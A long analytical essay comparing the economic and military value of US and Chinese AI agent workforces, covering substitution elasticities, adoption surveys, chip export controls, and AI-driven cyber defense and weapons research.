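Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* puts the elasticity far higher. Epoch used GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations and classified 34% as work a person can do from home with a computer. It then estimated how much the American economy would grow if AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000. The economy would double at an elasticity of 0.5, which Epoch considers pessimistic, and grow more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10.

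The pessimistic result is higher than the 50% rise that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for the same elasticity and nearly the same share of work, mostly because Epoch AI assumes that half of displaced workers move to jobs that AI can't do remotely. If workers are spread in proportion to tasks, those who move are 17% of the workforce and join the 66% already in such jobs. That raises the supply of in-person labor by about 26%, and multiplying the formula's 1.5 by 1.26 gives about 1.9. Displaced workers can therefore relieve part of the bottleneck if they are able and willing to do the remaining jobs.

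The optimistic result relies on two pieces of evidence. One is the pandemic, when about a third of American workers worked from home and output fell by 9.2% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. The analysis takes this as a sign that remote work can replace in-person work. But most people at home kept doing their old jobs, while nurses, truck drivers and power plant operators still went to work. The episode may show only that many office jobs could already be done from home.

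Epoch AI acknowledges this reading but replies that the gains would still be very large, because AI could then do more than 34% of all work. That is true, but a larger share doesn't remove the ceiling on those gains. If AI did half of all work with infinite productivity, output would double at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about a third at 0.3, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula.

The other evidence is how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones. A review of 682 estimates found that most elasticities of substitution were between 1 and 3, with a value closer to 4 after correcting for unpublished studies. The comparison with AI is imperfect here too, because an accountant can stack shelves if necessary, but an AI agent can't without a robot.

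### Getting around the scarce input

AI workers may also help remove bottlenecks. Amodei calls the laws of physics an absolute limit on intelligence, but he expects that over time AI will work around many of the other limits he lists. Researchers with AI might learn from cell cultures what they now need live animals to learn, build a larger particle accelerator sooner, or improve the way regulators run clinical trials.

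Amodei also argues that the number of researchers should matter a lot in biology, because many of the major discoveries there don't depend on one another and can be worked on at the same time. Some also came long after they had become possible. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. With more researchers, someone might have noticed earlier. Extra agents can also start more drug trials, but they can't make a five-year trial finish sooner.

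Elasticities also tend to rise over time as companies reorganize. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines replace labor more easily once companies can change which tasks they give to machines, so 0.3 describes an economy that has not yet adjusted. In the two-input example, nine times the AI labor would produce a 1.8-fold gain at an elasticity of 0.5 and a threefold gain at an elasticity of 1. But the elasticity could also fall, because companies will probably start by replacing the in-person work that is easiest to replace, and the remaining work will be harder.

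Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti leave out much of this. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. The model also omits digital workers, which a country could add by investing in them. In Coey's view, they could relieve the main drag on growth, the slowly growing supply of human labor. Digital workers could do this for tasks that need only a computer. But Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused dementia patient at night, and these jobs would also need robots.

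In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks software no longer holds robots back and the remaining problems are fairly ordinary engineering. The post also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor is no longer the scarce input. This goes too far, because Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and the elasticity would then determine how much an energy shortage slows growth.

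Factories also have to build the robots. According to Kording and Marinescu, the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. Unless robot prices start falling much faster, robots will remain scarce compared with AI workers for some time.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens if all these obstacles eventually fall. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. If AI can do every kind of work and compute keeps growing, AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work. From then on, people's labor only adds to that of the machines:

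output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace human workers) + the value of supplementary work left to people

A is the constant output from one unit of compute. In this world, more chips always mean more output. Suppose we leave out supplementary work and count the American workforce as equivalent to 1 unit of compute and the Chinese workforce, which is roughly four times as large, as equivalent to 4. If the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, American output is twice China's. If compute then grows a hundredfold in both countries, the output ratio rises to 8.7 to 1, close to the 9 to 1 ratio of their compute.

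Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, describes a distant end point and gives no date for it. He also assumes that computers can control whatever machines the work requires, and where necessary he counts energy as part of compute. Nine times as many chips would then produce nine times as much only if there were also nine times as much energy and enough machines to match. Epoch AI's *GATE* is an intermediate case. It includes costs for expanding capital quickly, limits on energy, and an optional input, such as land, that no investment can increase. But its users choose how strongly AI and human work complement each other, so the model can't settle the dispute about the elasticity.

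In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on removing the last bottlenecks. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even then, the largest gains come at the end. An AI workforce could therefore be worth much more in 2045 than one of the same size is now.

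### What has happened so far

Science is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI can propose ideas much faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the largest new problem for policymakers and science funders, and says peer review will need help to keep up. A validation bottleneck is what a low elasticity would look like in research, although the paper's evidence rests on the views of people who build these systems.

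Returns to research were already falling before AI agents arrived. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that the number of researchers had kept rising while research productivity fell by 8% to 10% a year across all fields. Kording and Marinescu read this as a sign that adding intelligence brings diminishing returns. Productivity may also have fallen because scientists made the easy discoveries first, in which case AI researchers would be left with the hard ones too.

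For ordinary work, Kording and Marinescu compare some studies of particular jobs and tasks, which found that generative AI raised productivity by 15% to 56%, with studies across all industries, which found much smaller gains. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in Danish administrative data that workers with chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Bick and colleagues (2025) interviewed a representative sample of working-age Americans in August and November 2024. Those who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their time, which came to 1.4% across the whole population.

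The small gains could mean that bottlenecks are strong, or that the companies had barely begun to use AI. Both studies also looked at people using AI as a tool, so they are weak evidence about agents that work alone. Still, they are a reason not to value an AI workforce by simply multiplying the number of agents by a human salary.

### What each country has for its AI workers to use

Complements matter for the contest between the United States and China because each country has different ones. Chinese manufacturing output was roughly 1.6 times American manufacturing output in 2023, according to the World Bank. China also generates more than twice as much electricity, and according to the International Federation of Robotics it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The American service sector produces about twice as much as China's. American companies can also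 raise money more easily, and American software companies already have customers around the world who could buy what agents make.

These comparisons use market exchange rates, which understate China's real capacity in both sectors because prices are lower there. An analyst should also avoid counting electricity twice. The power that runs AI chips is already part of the headcount, so only the power left for factories and other users is a complement.

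We can put these ratios into the two-input formula at an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose that in services the United States has 2 units of the other input and China has 1, while in manufacturing the United States has 1 and China has 1.6. American AI labor is nine times as large throughout, but both workforces grow tenfold from one row to the next:

| AI labor in the US and China | American lead in services | American lead in manufacturing |
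|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90 and 10 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 900 and 100 | 2.0 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

In manufacturing, China overtakes the United States even though the ratio of AI workers never changes. Once both countries have plenty of AI labor, output depends almost entirely on the other input, and China has more of it. The starting amounts are arbitrary, so the table doesn't predict when this would happen, but it shows that faster AI progress could make a lead in the number of AI workers worth less.

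How the American lead changes as AI workforces grow depends on the elasticity. At exactly 1, the lead would stay at 4.2 to one in services and 2.4 to one in manufacturing. Above 1, both leads would climb toward nine to one, and chips would matter more each year. Someone who expects explosive growth because AI can replace almost everything should therefore expect export controls to matter a great deal, while someone who believes in strong bottlenecks should worry more about American factories.

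An American company can have its agents design a product and pay a manufacturer in China, South Korea or Germany to make it, so the United States doesn't have to own every factory it uses. But the owner of a scarce input can charge a high price for it. In the two-input example at an elasticity of 0.5, AI labor earns half of all income at the start and only a tenth after it has grown ninefold. If American agents depended on Chinese factories, much of the gain from having more agents would go to China, and in a war the United States would lose access to those factories.

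Each country can also try to build what it lacks. China wants more chips, but export controls slow it down. No foreign government can similarly stop the United States from building factories and power plants, and it has the capital to pay for them. But it also needs time, permits and skilled workers, and having nine times as many AI workers may help only a little with those.

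## Checking how fast an economy can put AI workers to use

A country's chips may be able to run more agents than its companies and government agencies can employ. Before a law firm gives work to an agent, it has to decide which files the agent may read, who checks its drafts and who answers for its mistakes. The AI labor actually at work is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

AI workers in use = the smaller of (agents the chips can run) and (agents that organizations can employ)

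Suppose the United States can run 45 million AI agents and China 5 million. If American organizations can use only 15 million of theirs and Chinese organizations can use all 5 million, the United States has a nine-to-one lead in capacity but only a three-to-one lead in agents in use.

The second number depends on diffusion, which here means the spread of AI into everyday use within a country. The spread of AI techniques between countries is a different process that mainly affects how long a lead lasts.

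### Japan's lead in chips

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen mainly by using new technologies widely, not by inventing them or dominating the industries that make them. Wellisz (2024) writes in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that Ding disputes the theory that a few leading industries determine which country comes out ahead. Ding focuses instead on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity slowly but across many industries.

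One of Ding's cases is Japan, which led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Its companies came to make most of the world's memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding's explanation, as summarized in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, is that American employers put computers to work in more of the economy. They could draw on a large supply of software engineers and computer scientists to adapt computers to each business. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for this kind of supply. American productivity growth sped up after 1995, and much of the gain came from industries that used computers, such as retail and wholesale trade.

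Japan led in chips and still fell behind, but this may not count against the idea that chips decide economic power, because Japan sold its chips to anyone who would pay. An American bank in 1990 could buy a computer full of Japanese memory, while a Chinese bank in 2026 can't freely buy Nvidia's best processors. Countries that adopt technology well can overtake the leading producer only if they can get the hardware, which export controls try to prevent.

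Ding also argues, in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that China is much worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. His book concludes that the United States is currently better placed to train the people AI requires. If he is right, slow Chinese adoption would add to the American lead. However, his theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and in all three people had to learn to operate the new machines.

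### Why adoption could take decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers first develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the products, and much later people and organizations change how they work to suit them. Rapid progress in the first stage doesn't necessarily speed up the last.

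Narayanan stresses that a model can do well on tests without becoming a product that people find useful. The essay's example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. People can also have access to a product but use it little. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

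In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later defense of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can now get a new AI tool instantly, but reply that meaningful integration still takes time. They have kept a position they formed before agents could finish tasks of several hours, and a forecast based on chatbots may underestimate how fast an economy can put agents to use.

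### Agents as remote staff

The main reply is that agents are easier to adopt than earlier technologies. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Office computers were useful only once people learned to use them. An agent can read the same manuals as a new employee and use the software the company already has. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls such an agent a "drop-in remote worker" and expects companies to find it far easier to use than today's chatbots. Adoption might then be slow for years and speed up suddenly once agents are good enough.

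The reply also weakens Ding's argument about skills. If agents can write the software that connects them to a company's systems, a shortage of engineers matters less. A company that has taught one agent to process insurance claims can also run a thousand copies of it without training each one.

Companies can already hire remote staff in low-wage countries, but most hire only as many as they can manage. Remote employees still need instructions, access to confidential data and someone to judge their work. If every 10 AI agents needed one full-time supervisor, 45 million agents would need 4.5 million supervisors. At one supervisor per 100 agents, they would need 450,000. How fast companies adopt agents therefore depends heavily on how much agents can supervise one another.

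New companies may also design their work around AI agents from the start and take business from rivals that adopt them more slowly. That could change an economy faster than reorganizing old companies would, although hospitals, utilities and government agencies rarely face such competitors.

### What the adoption surveys count

American surveys give very different results because their questions and respondents differ. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports on a survey of whether firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses a more detailed supplement to the same survey and weights the results by employment. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives results from a separate survey of individuals. For China, the best-known official figure comes from CNNIC, the agency that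 publishes the country's internet statistics.

| Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | AI in any business function | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% to 20% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Very large US firms in information, professional services and finance | AI in at least one business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50% to 60% |
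| US workers | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US adults | Generative AI outside work | November 2025 | 50% |
| People in China | Any generative AI product | June 2025 | 36.5% |

The Chinese figure can't show which country's employers are ahead, because it is older than the American ones and includes AI use outside work, such as a student asking a chatbot for help with homework.

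Comparisons over time can mislead too. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. Part of the rise to 18% at the end of 2025 comes from this change. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption under the old question had grown by 68% in the year to September.

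Firms in the supplement expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. At that rate, it would take another four years for half of American firms to use AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms predicted their own adoption well in the first half of 2025, so their forecast deserves some weight. The world's stock of AI compute, by contrast, tripled in 2025.

The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how many AI workers are in use, because a bakery that asks a chatbot for one advertisement counts as much as a bank running 10,000 agents. In the supplement, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer functions. A few heavy users could use all the capacity of every chip in the country even if most firms never adopted AI.

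### China's AI+ targets

China's government has set targets for AI adoption in a way the United States has not. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for its AI Plus (AI+) initiative. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists the initiative's six fields as science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. The guidelines call for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027, according to the translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The target for 2030 is 90%.

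The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the guidelines don't explain how officials will measure penetration. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* takes penetration to mean that AI assistants and agents will become as common as smartphones and mobile payments. A later manufacturing plan, also translated by CSET, is more concrete and calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises that other companies can copy.

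China could reach 70% adoption without putting many AI workers to use. If 70% of its population, about a billion people, each used an agent for five minutes a day, spread evenly over the day, about 3.5 million agents would be running at once. An hour each would require about 42 million. At the middle values used earlier to convert chips into workers, the 2.84 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025 would run about 5.7 million agents. China therefore had enough chips for five minutes of use per person a day but not nearly enough for an hour, unless small models running on phones handled most of the tasks.

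### A test for the binding limit

Prices and waiting times can show whether chips or adoption hold back a country's AI workforce:

| Evidence | If chips are the limit | If adoption is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a given type of chip | Rises | Falls as supply grows |
| New orders | Buyers wait for months | Sellers hold unsold stock |
| Access to AI services | Providers ration heavy users | Providers offer discounts to find users |
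| Installed chips | Busy most of the time | Often idle |

Analysts need to check why chips are idle, because the chips may lack electricity or, like the H200s in Hong Kong, government approval. In either case, idle chips are not evidence about demand from companies.

High chip rents don't prove that employers want more agents, either, because research could be pushing the rents up. In that case, chips still limit the total amount of AI work, but an additional chip may go to an experiment rather than to an office agent.

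Analysts should also compare prices only within one index. In one index, the Nvidia B300 rented for $7.19 an hour on November 24, 2026. Four days later, it rented for $10.85 in a different index, reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Comparing these two figures would suggest a 51% rise, although the price was falling in both indexes.

### The United States

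Most of the evidence suggests that chips were the limit on deploying AI workers in the United States through October 2026. The hourly rent for a B300 chip rose 70%, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices for four types of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% on October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Chips normally get cheaper as they age, so a rise of that size means demand was growing faster than supply.

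The B300's rent then fell 7% by November 24, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". The fall followed the US rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, so the unsold servers and falling rents are not clear evidence that adoption had become the limit. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies, and Asian data centers were looking for American customers for their spare capacity.

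The rule had removed some of the buyers, so rents could have fallen without any change in adoption in the United States. Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier. New B300 orders still took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, and rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose in the last week of November. Chips therefore still seem to be the limit, though a looser one than in October. If rents keep falling after buyers have absorbed the chips meant for China, that would be much better evidence of slow adoption.

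This is consistent with the low share of American firms that use AI, because developers, large companies and foreign users can together take up all the available chips. Broader adoption would raise chip rents further before it raised the number of AI agents.

### China

The shortage is more obvious in China. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that the servers are offered there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. If a buyer ran all eight chips in a server without a break for four years, the purchase price alone would come to about $12 per chip per hour, well above the $7.19 that others paid in rent. The premium partly covers the seller's legal risk, and the servers may not sell at the asking price. But few sellers would ask so much if companies had plenty of idle chips.

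*Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alibaba's AI cloud business grew 53% in its latest quarter, and that its chief executive said growth might slow to between 30% and 45% until the company's own chips were ready. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president said its next model would take longer to train. Executives would rather blame a chip shortage than weak demand, but the black-market prices support their explanation.

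The November rule probably made the shortage worse. A data center anywhere now needs an American license to serve companies with headquarters in China (Garcia Herrero, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026). Renting chips abroad had met at most about a quarter of China's demand for AI compute, according to an industry estimate reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (*GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%！中国公司合法远程租用位于他国英伟达芯片被堵死*, 2026). ChinaTalk's median estimates imply a larger share, 36% of the compute Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. Domestic chips may fill part of the gap. Alibaba's chief executive said that Chinese computing power was growing faster than expected (Yicai Global, *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, 2026).

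### When controls reduce AI labor

Export controls reduce the AI labor at work only where chips are the limit. Suppose China can run 5 million agents and a new control cuts that to 4 million:

| Agents Chinese organizations can employ | In use before | In use after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3 million | 3 million | None |
| 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 4 million | 0.5 million |
| 8 million | 5 million | 4 million | 1 million |

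Current evidence puts China closest to the last row. The loss in output would be smaller than the loss in agents, because companies short of chips give up their least valuable uses first.

Which limit applies can also change over time. Suppose Chinese organizations can employ 3 million agents now and that number doubles each year, while chip capacity starts at 5 million agents and grows by 40% a year. A control that removes a fifth of that capacity doesn't reduce the number of agents at work at first. It reduces the number by 400,000 after one year and by almost 2 million after two, because adoption has overtaken the supply of chips. An analyst who looked only at the first year would conclude that the control had failed.

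Chinese success with AI+ would make export controls more effective, since every company that learned to use agents would compete for the same scarce chips. A shortage may also slow that learning, because companies can't learn to use agents they can't get. In the United States, more chips add AI labor only as long as organizations can put it to use. If adoption became the limit, additional chips would sit idle or go to research, and training managers to use agents would expand the AI workforce more than building data centers would.

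## Judging the military and cyber value of AI headcount

Armed forces could use AI workers to attack and defend computer networks, analyze intelligence, plan operations, design weapons and control drones. Some of these jobs need only a few thousand AI workers, and others depend on factories and testing as much as civilian production does. A nine-to-one compute ratio can therefore matter a great deal for some military tasks and hardly at all for others.

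### Several defenders for every attacker

Parrack claims that a ninefold lead would let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. The arithmetic is right. If China had 1 unit of AI labor and used a tenth of it for attacks, the United States would have 9 units and could assign five defenders to each attacker using only 0.5 of them. It would have 8.5 units left, and China would have 0.9.

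But this assumes that defensive work grows with the number of attackers. It may instead grow with the number of systems to protect. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the most capable AI for every point where an intruder could get in, while attackers can still afford to concentrate on one part of a system. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which one person with a few hundred agents broke into 395 organizations, half of them schools. If there were 300 agents, placing ten defending agents at each victim would have required about 13 for every attacking agent. Defenders would also have had to protect every other organization the attacker might have chosen.

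Defenders have an advantage too, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. Suppose nine defenders for every attacker search the same program, all with equally good models. The defenders will find a given flaw first 90% of the time. If the program has 100 serious flaws, the attackers will still find about 10 of them first.

### What Claude Mythos Preview showed

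The best evidence on AI in cyber operations comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", though it is a general-purpose model. Anthropic withheld it from public release and gave access to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a program to repair important software before attackers get similar models.

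One user was Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which fixed 423 security bugs in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives the 2025 average as 21.5 a month, so Mozilla fixed more in April than in all of 2025. Of the 423 bugs, Mythos Preview found 271 that were fixed in a single release and roughly 37 that were fixed in others. The rest came from other models, older techniques and outside reports.

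Both quality and quantity contributed to this result. Mozilla credits more capable models and much better methods of directing them. It had built its system around Claude Opus 4.6, with many searches running in parallel, and then switched to the newer Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found over ten times as many bugs with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla was improving its methods during those months, so the tenfold rise doesn't measure the effect of the model alone.

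Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months). Its advantage in finding flaws is less certain, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

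Britain's AI Security Institute held quantity constant by giving each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt to take over a simulated company network, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to complete them all, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version also got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the British networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

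More computation also helps, but with diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, nine times the tokens would add about 17 points. A run of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 100,000 runs would cost a million dollars, which either government could easily afford.

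A few months' lead in model quality could have lasting effects in cyber operations. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that a country that gets better models first could plant exploits in an opponent's software and use them to deter attacks. That access could outlast the lead unless the opponent found and removed it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

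Project Glasswing was soon finding flaws faster than people could fix them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort.

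The backlog has grown since then. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record in November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. These figures overstate the problem somewhat. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without appearing in the record. Companies can also fix their own code faster. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using another model.

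The delay matters because attackers keep searching while users wait for the repair. Suppose the attackers would take 100 days on average to find a given flaw, and their chance of finding it is the same every day. Defenders with nine times as many agents would find it in 11 days on average. The chance that users have the repair before the attackers find the flaw is then:

| Defenders per attacker | Immediate repair | Repair takes 14 days | Repair takes 90 days |
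|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 87% | 41% |

If repairs take 90 days, going from nine defenders per attacker to an unlimited number adds only four percentage points, while cutting the delay to 14 days adds 41. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, expects this to favor attackers, who don't have to wait for budgets or for a committee to approve changes. AI agents can write and test repairs too, but many hospitals and factories will still hesitate to install them on machines that must keep running.

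Defenders may do better over time, since a program has a limited number of flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mozilla saw the models repeatedly try a known route past one of Firefox's protective barriers and fail, because its engineers had already blocked that whole class of attack. Extra defenders are most useful if they start early and software owners act on what they find.

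### Intelligence, planning and drones

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can read, so having many AI agents should help. Suppose an agency collects a billion messages a day and has agents write 100 tokens of notes on each. At 50 tokens per second, this would take about 23,000 agents working around the clock. But if they wrongly marked 1% of the messages as suspicious, human analysts would get 10 million false alarms a day. Switching to a model that made a tenth as many mistakes would help the agency more than having nine times as many agents that made the same mistakes.

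Planning and logistics need fewer agents, because the amount of work depends on the size of the armed forces. Agents can compare thousands of supply routes, but once they have found a good one, the army needs trucks and fuel. AI may still have much of its early military effect in planning and logistics. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding reports that electricity changed armed forces mainly through communication, transportation and logistics, and only over decades.

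Drones depend even less on the number of agents in data centers. A drone that has lost its radio link has to rely on the small processor it carries. If one agent in a data center could coordinate 100 drones, a million drones would need only 10,000 agents, but the country would still have to build the drones. Scharre (2026), who studies military technology, argues that cheap drones and AI are spreading to smaller states and armed groups and eroding America's advantage. A country short of AI chips can still fight with cheap drones.

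### Weapons research

Weapons research can use more agents because a country can work on many technologies at once. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, putting submarine detection 50 years ahead of what the newest American missile submarines would otherwise face at the end of their planned service.

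A ninefold lead in AI workers would probably speed up work on any single technology by less than nine times. If research speeds up with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate for AI research roughly implies, the country with nine times as many agents would work three times as fast. Sea trials and building prototypes could reduce that speedup further. The larger workforce would help more by letting the country work on sensors, materials, missile defense and hundreds of other projects at the same time.

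### Reserving chips for the military

The main objection to counting a whole country's AI workers is that a government can reserve chips for its most important tasks. Export controls may leave Chinese insurers and game studios short of agents without affecting the armed forces at all. At the middle values used earlier, one H100-equivalent that does nothing but run agents can support about four of them. ChinaTalk's median estimates put about 1.82 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025. A large military program would need very few of them:

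| Task | Agents at once | H100-equivalents | Share of the chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cyber campaigns with 300 agents each | 30,000 | 7,500 | 0.4% |
| Reading a billion messages a day | 23,000 | 5,800 | 0.3% |
| Coordinating a million drones | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 100 weapons projects with 950 agents each | 95,000 | 23,800 | 1.3% |
| Total | 158,000 | 39,600 | 2.2% |

The task sizes are assumptions, and older chips might run fewer agents. At 1.4 agents per chip, the rate Artificial Analysis measured for the H200, the tasks would require about 113,000 chips, or 6% of the stock. A government that considered the work vital could spare that many. The objection is strongest for cyber attack, espionage and drone control, where a military needs only a small part of even a restricted chip supply.

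The military case for a larger AI workforce is weaker for research. If China ran 100 weapons projects, each with a 1% chance of a major breakthrough, it could expect one breakthrough, while an American program with 900 such projects could expect nine. China could match the 900 projects with about 12% of its chips, which is a large share but possible. If the United States also used 12% of its own chips, its program would again be about nine times as large, and China could not match it.

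A long war would also require more AI agents than a peacetime reserve could supply. Attackers have to find a new flaw whenever an opponent repairs one, and commanders will want agents for unplanned tasks. If military demand rose tenfold, it would take about a fifth of the chips in China. The government could requisition them, as governments took control of steel in the Second World War, but those chips would then be unavailable for civilian work. The United States could meet the same demand with a much smaller share of its stock.

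National defense against cyber attacks is the hardest task to cover with a reserve. If a million organizations each needed ten defending agents, the total would be 10 million. At the middle values, that is almost twice as many as all the chips available to Chinese companies could run, but only about a third of what the American stock could run. A national lead in AI workers is therefore worth more for protecting a whole economy than for attacking one. Export controls would make it harder for China to defend its own companies but would do little to stop a small Chinese force from attacking American ones.

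### Whether China would win with equal AI

Amodei expects that China could pull ahead if both countries had equally good AI, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more "talent, capital, and focus" to military uses.

The evidence on capital doesn't strongly support the claim that China would outspend the United States on military AI. Anthropic's own policy paper says Chinese AI companies lack the revenue and capital to pay for the chips they need, and that American companies have a "colossal capital advantage". Chhabra told the Senate that China invests heavily in energy, talent and computing power, but those investments don't establish that it would outspend the United States on military AI. A summary of Scharre's interview with Rodriguez puts AI at about 1% of the US defense budget, so the Pentagon could increase that spending fivefold by shifting another 4% of its budget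 to AI.

Amodei's point about talent and focus is disputed. In ChinAI, Ding says that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate and that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between civilian industry and the military. His evidence describes how the two systems perform now, while Amodei is describing what China could do if its government made military AI a priority. The Chinese government can give orders to companies more easily, but the US government also gets help from private companies. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

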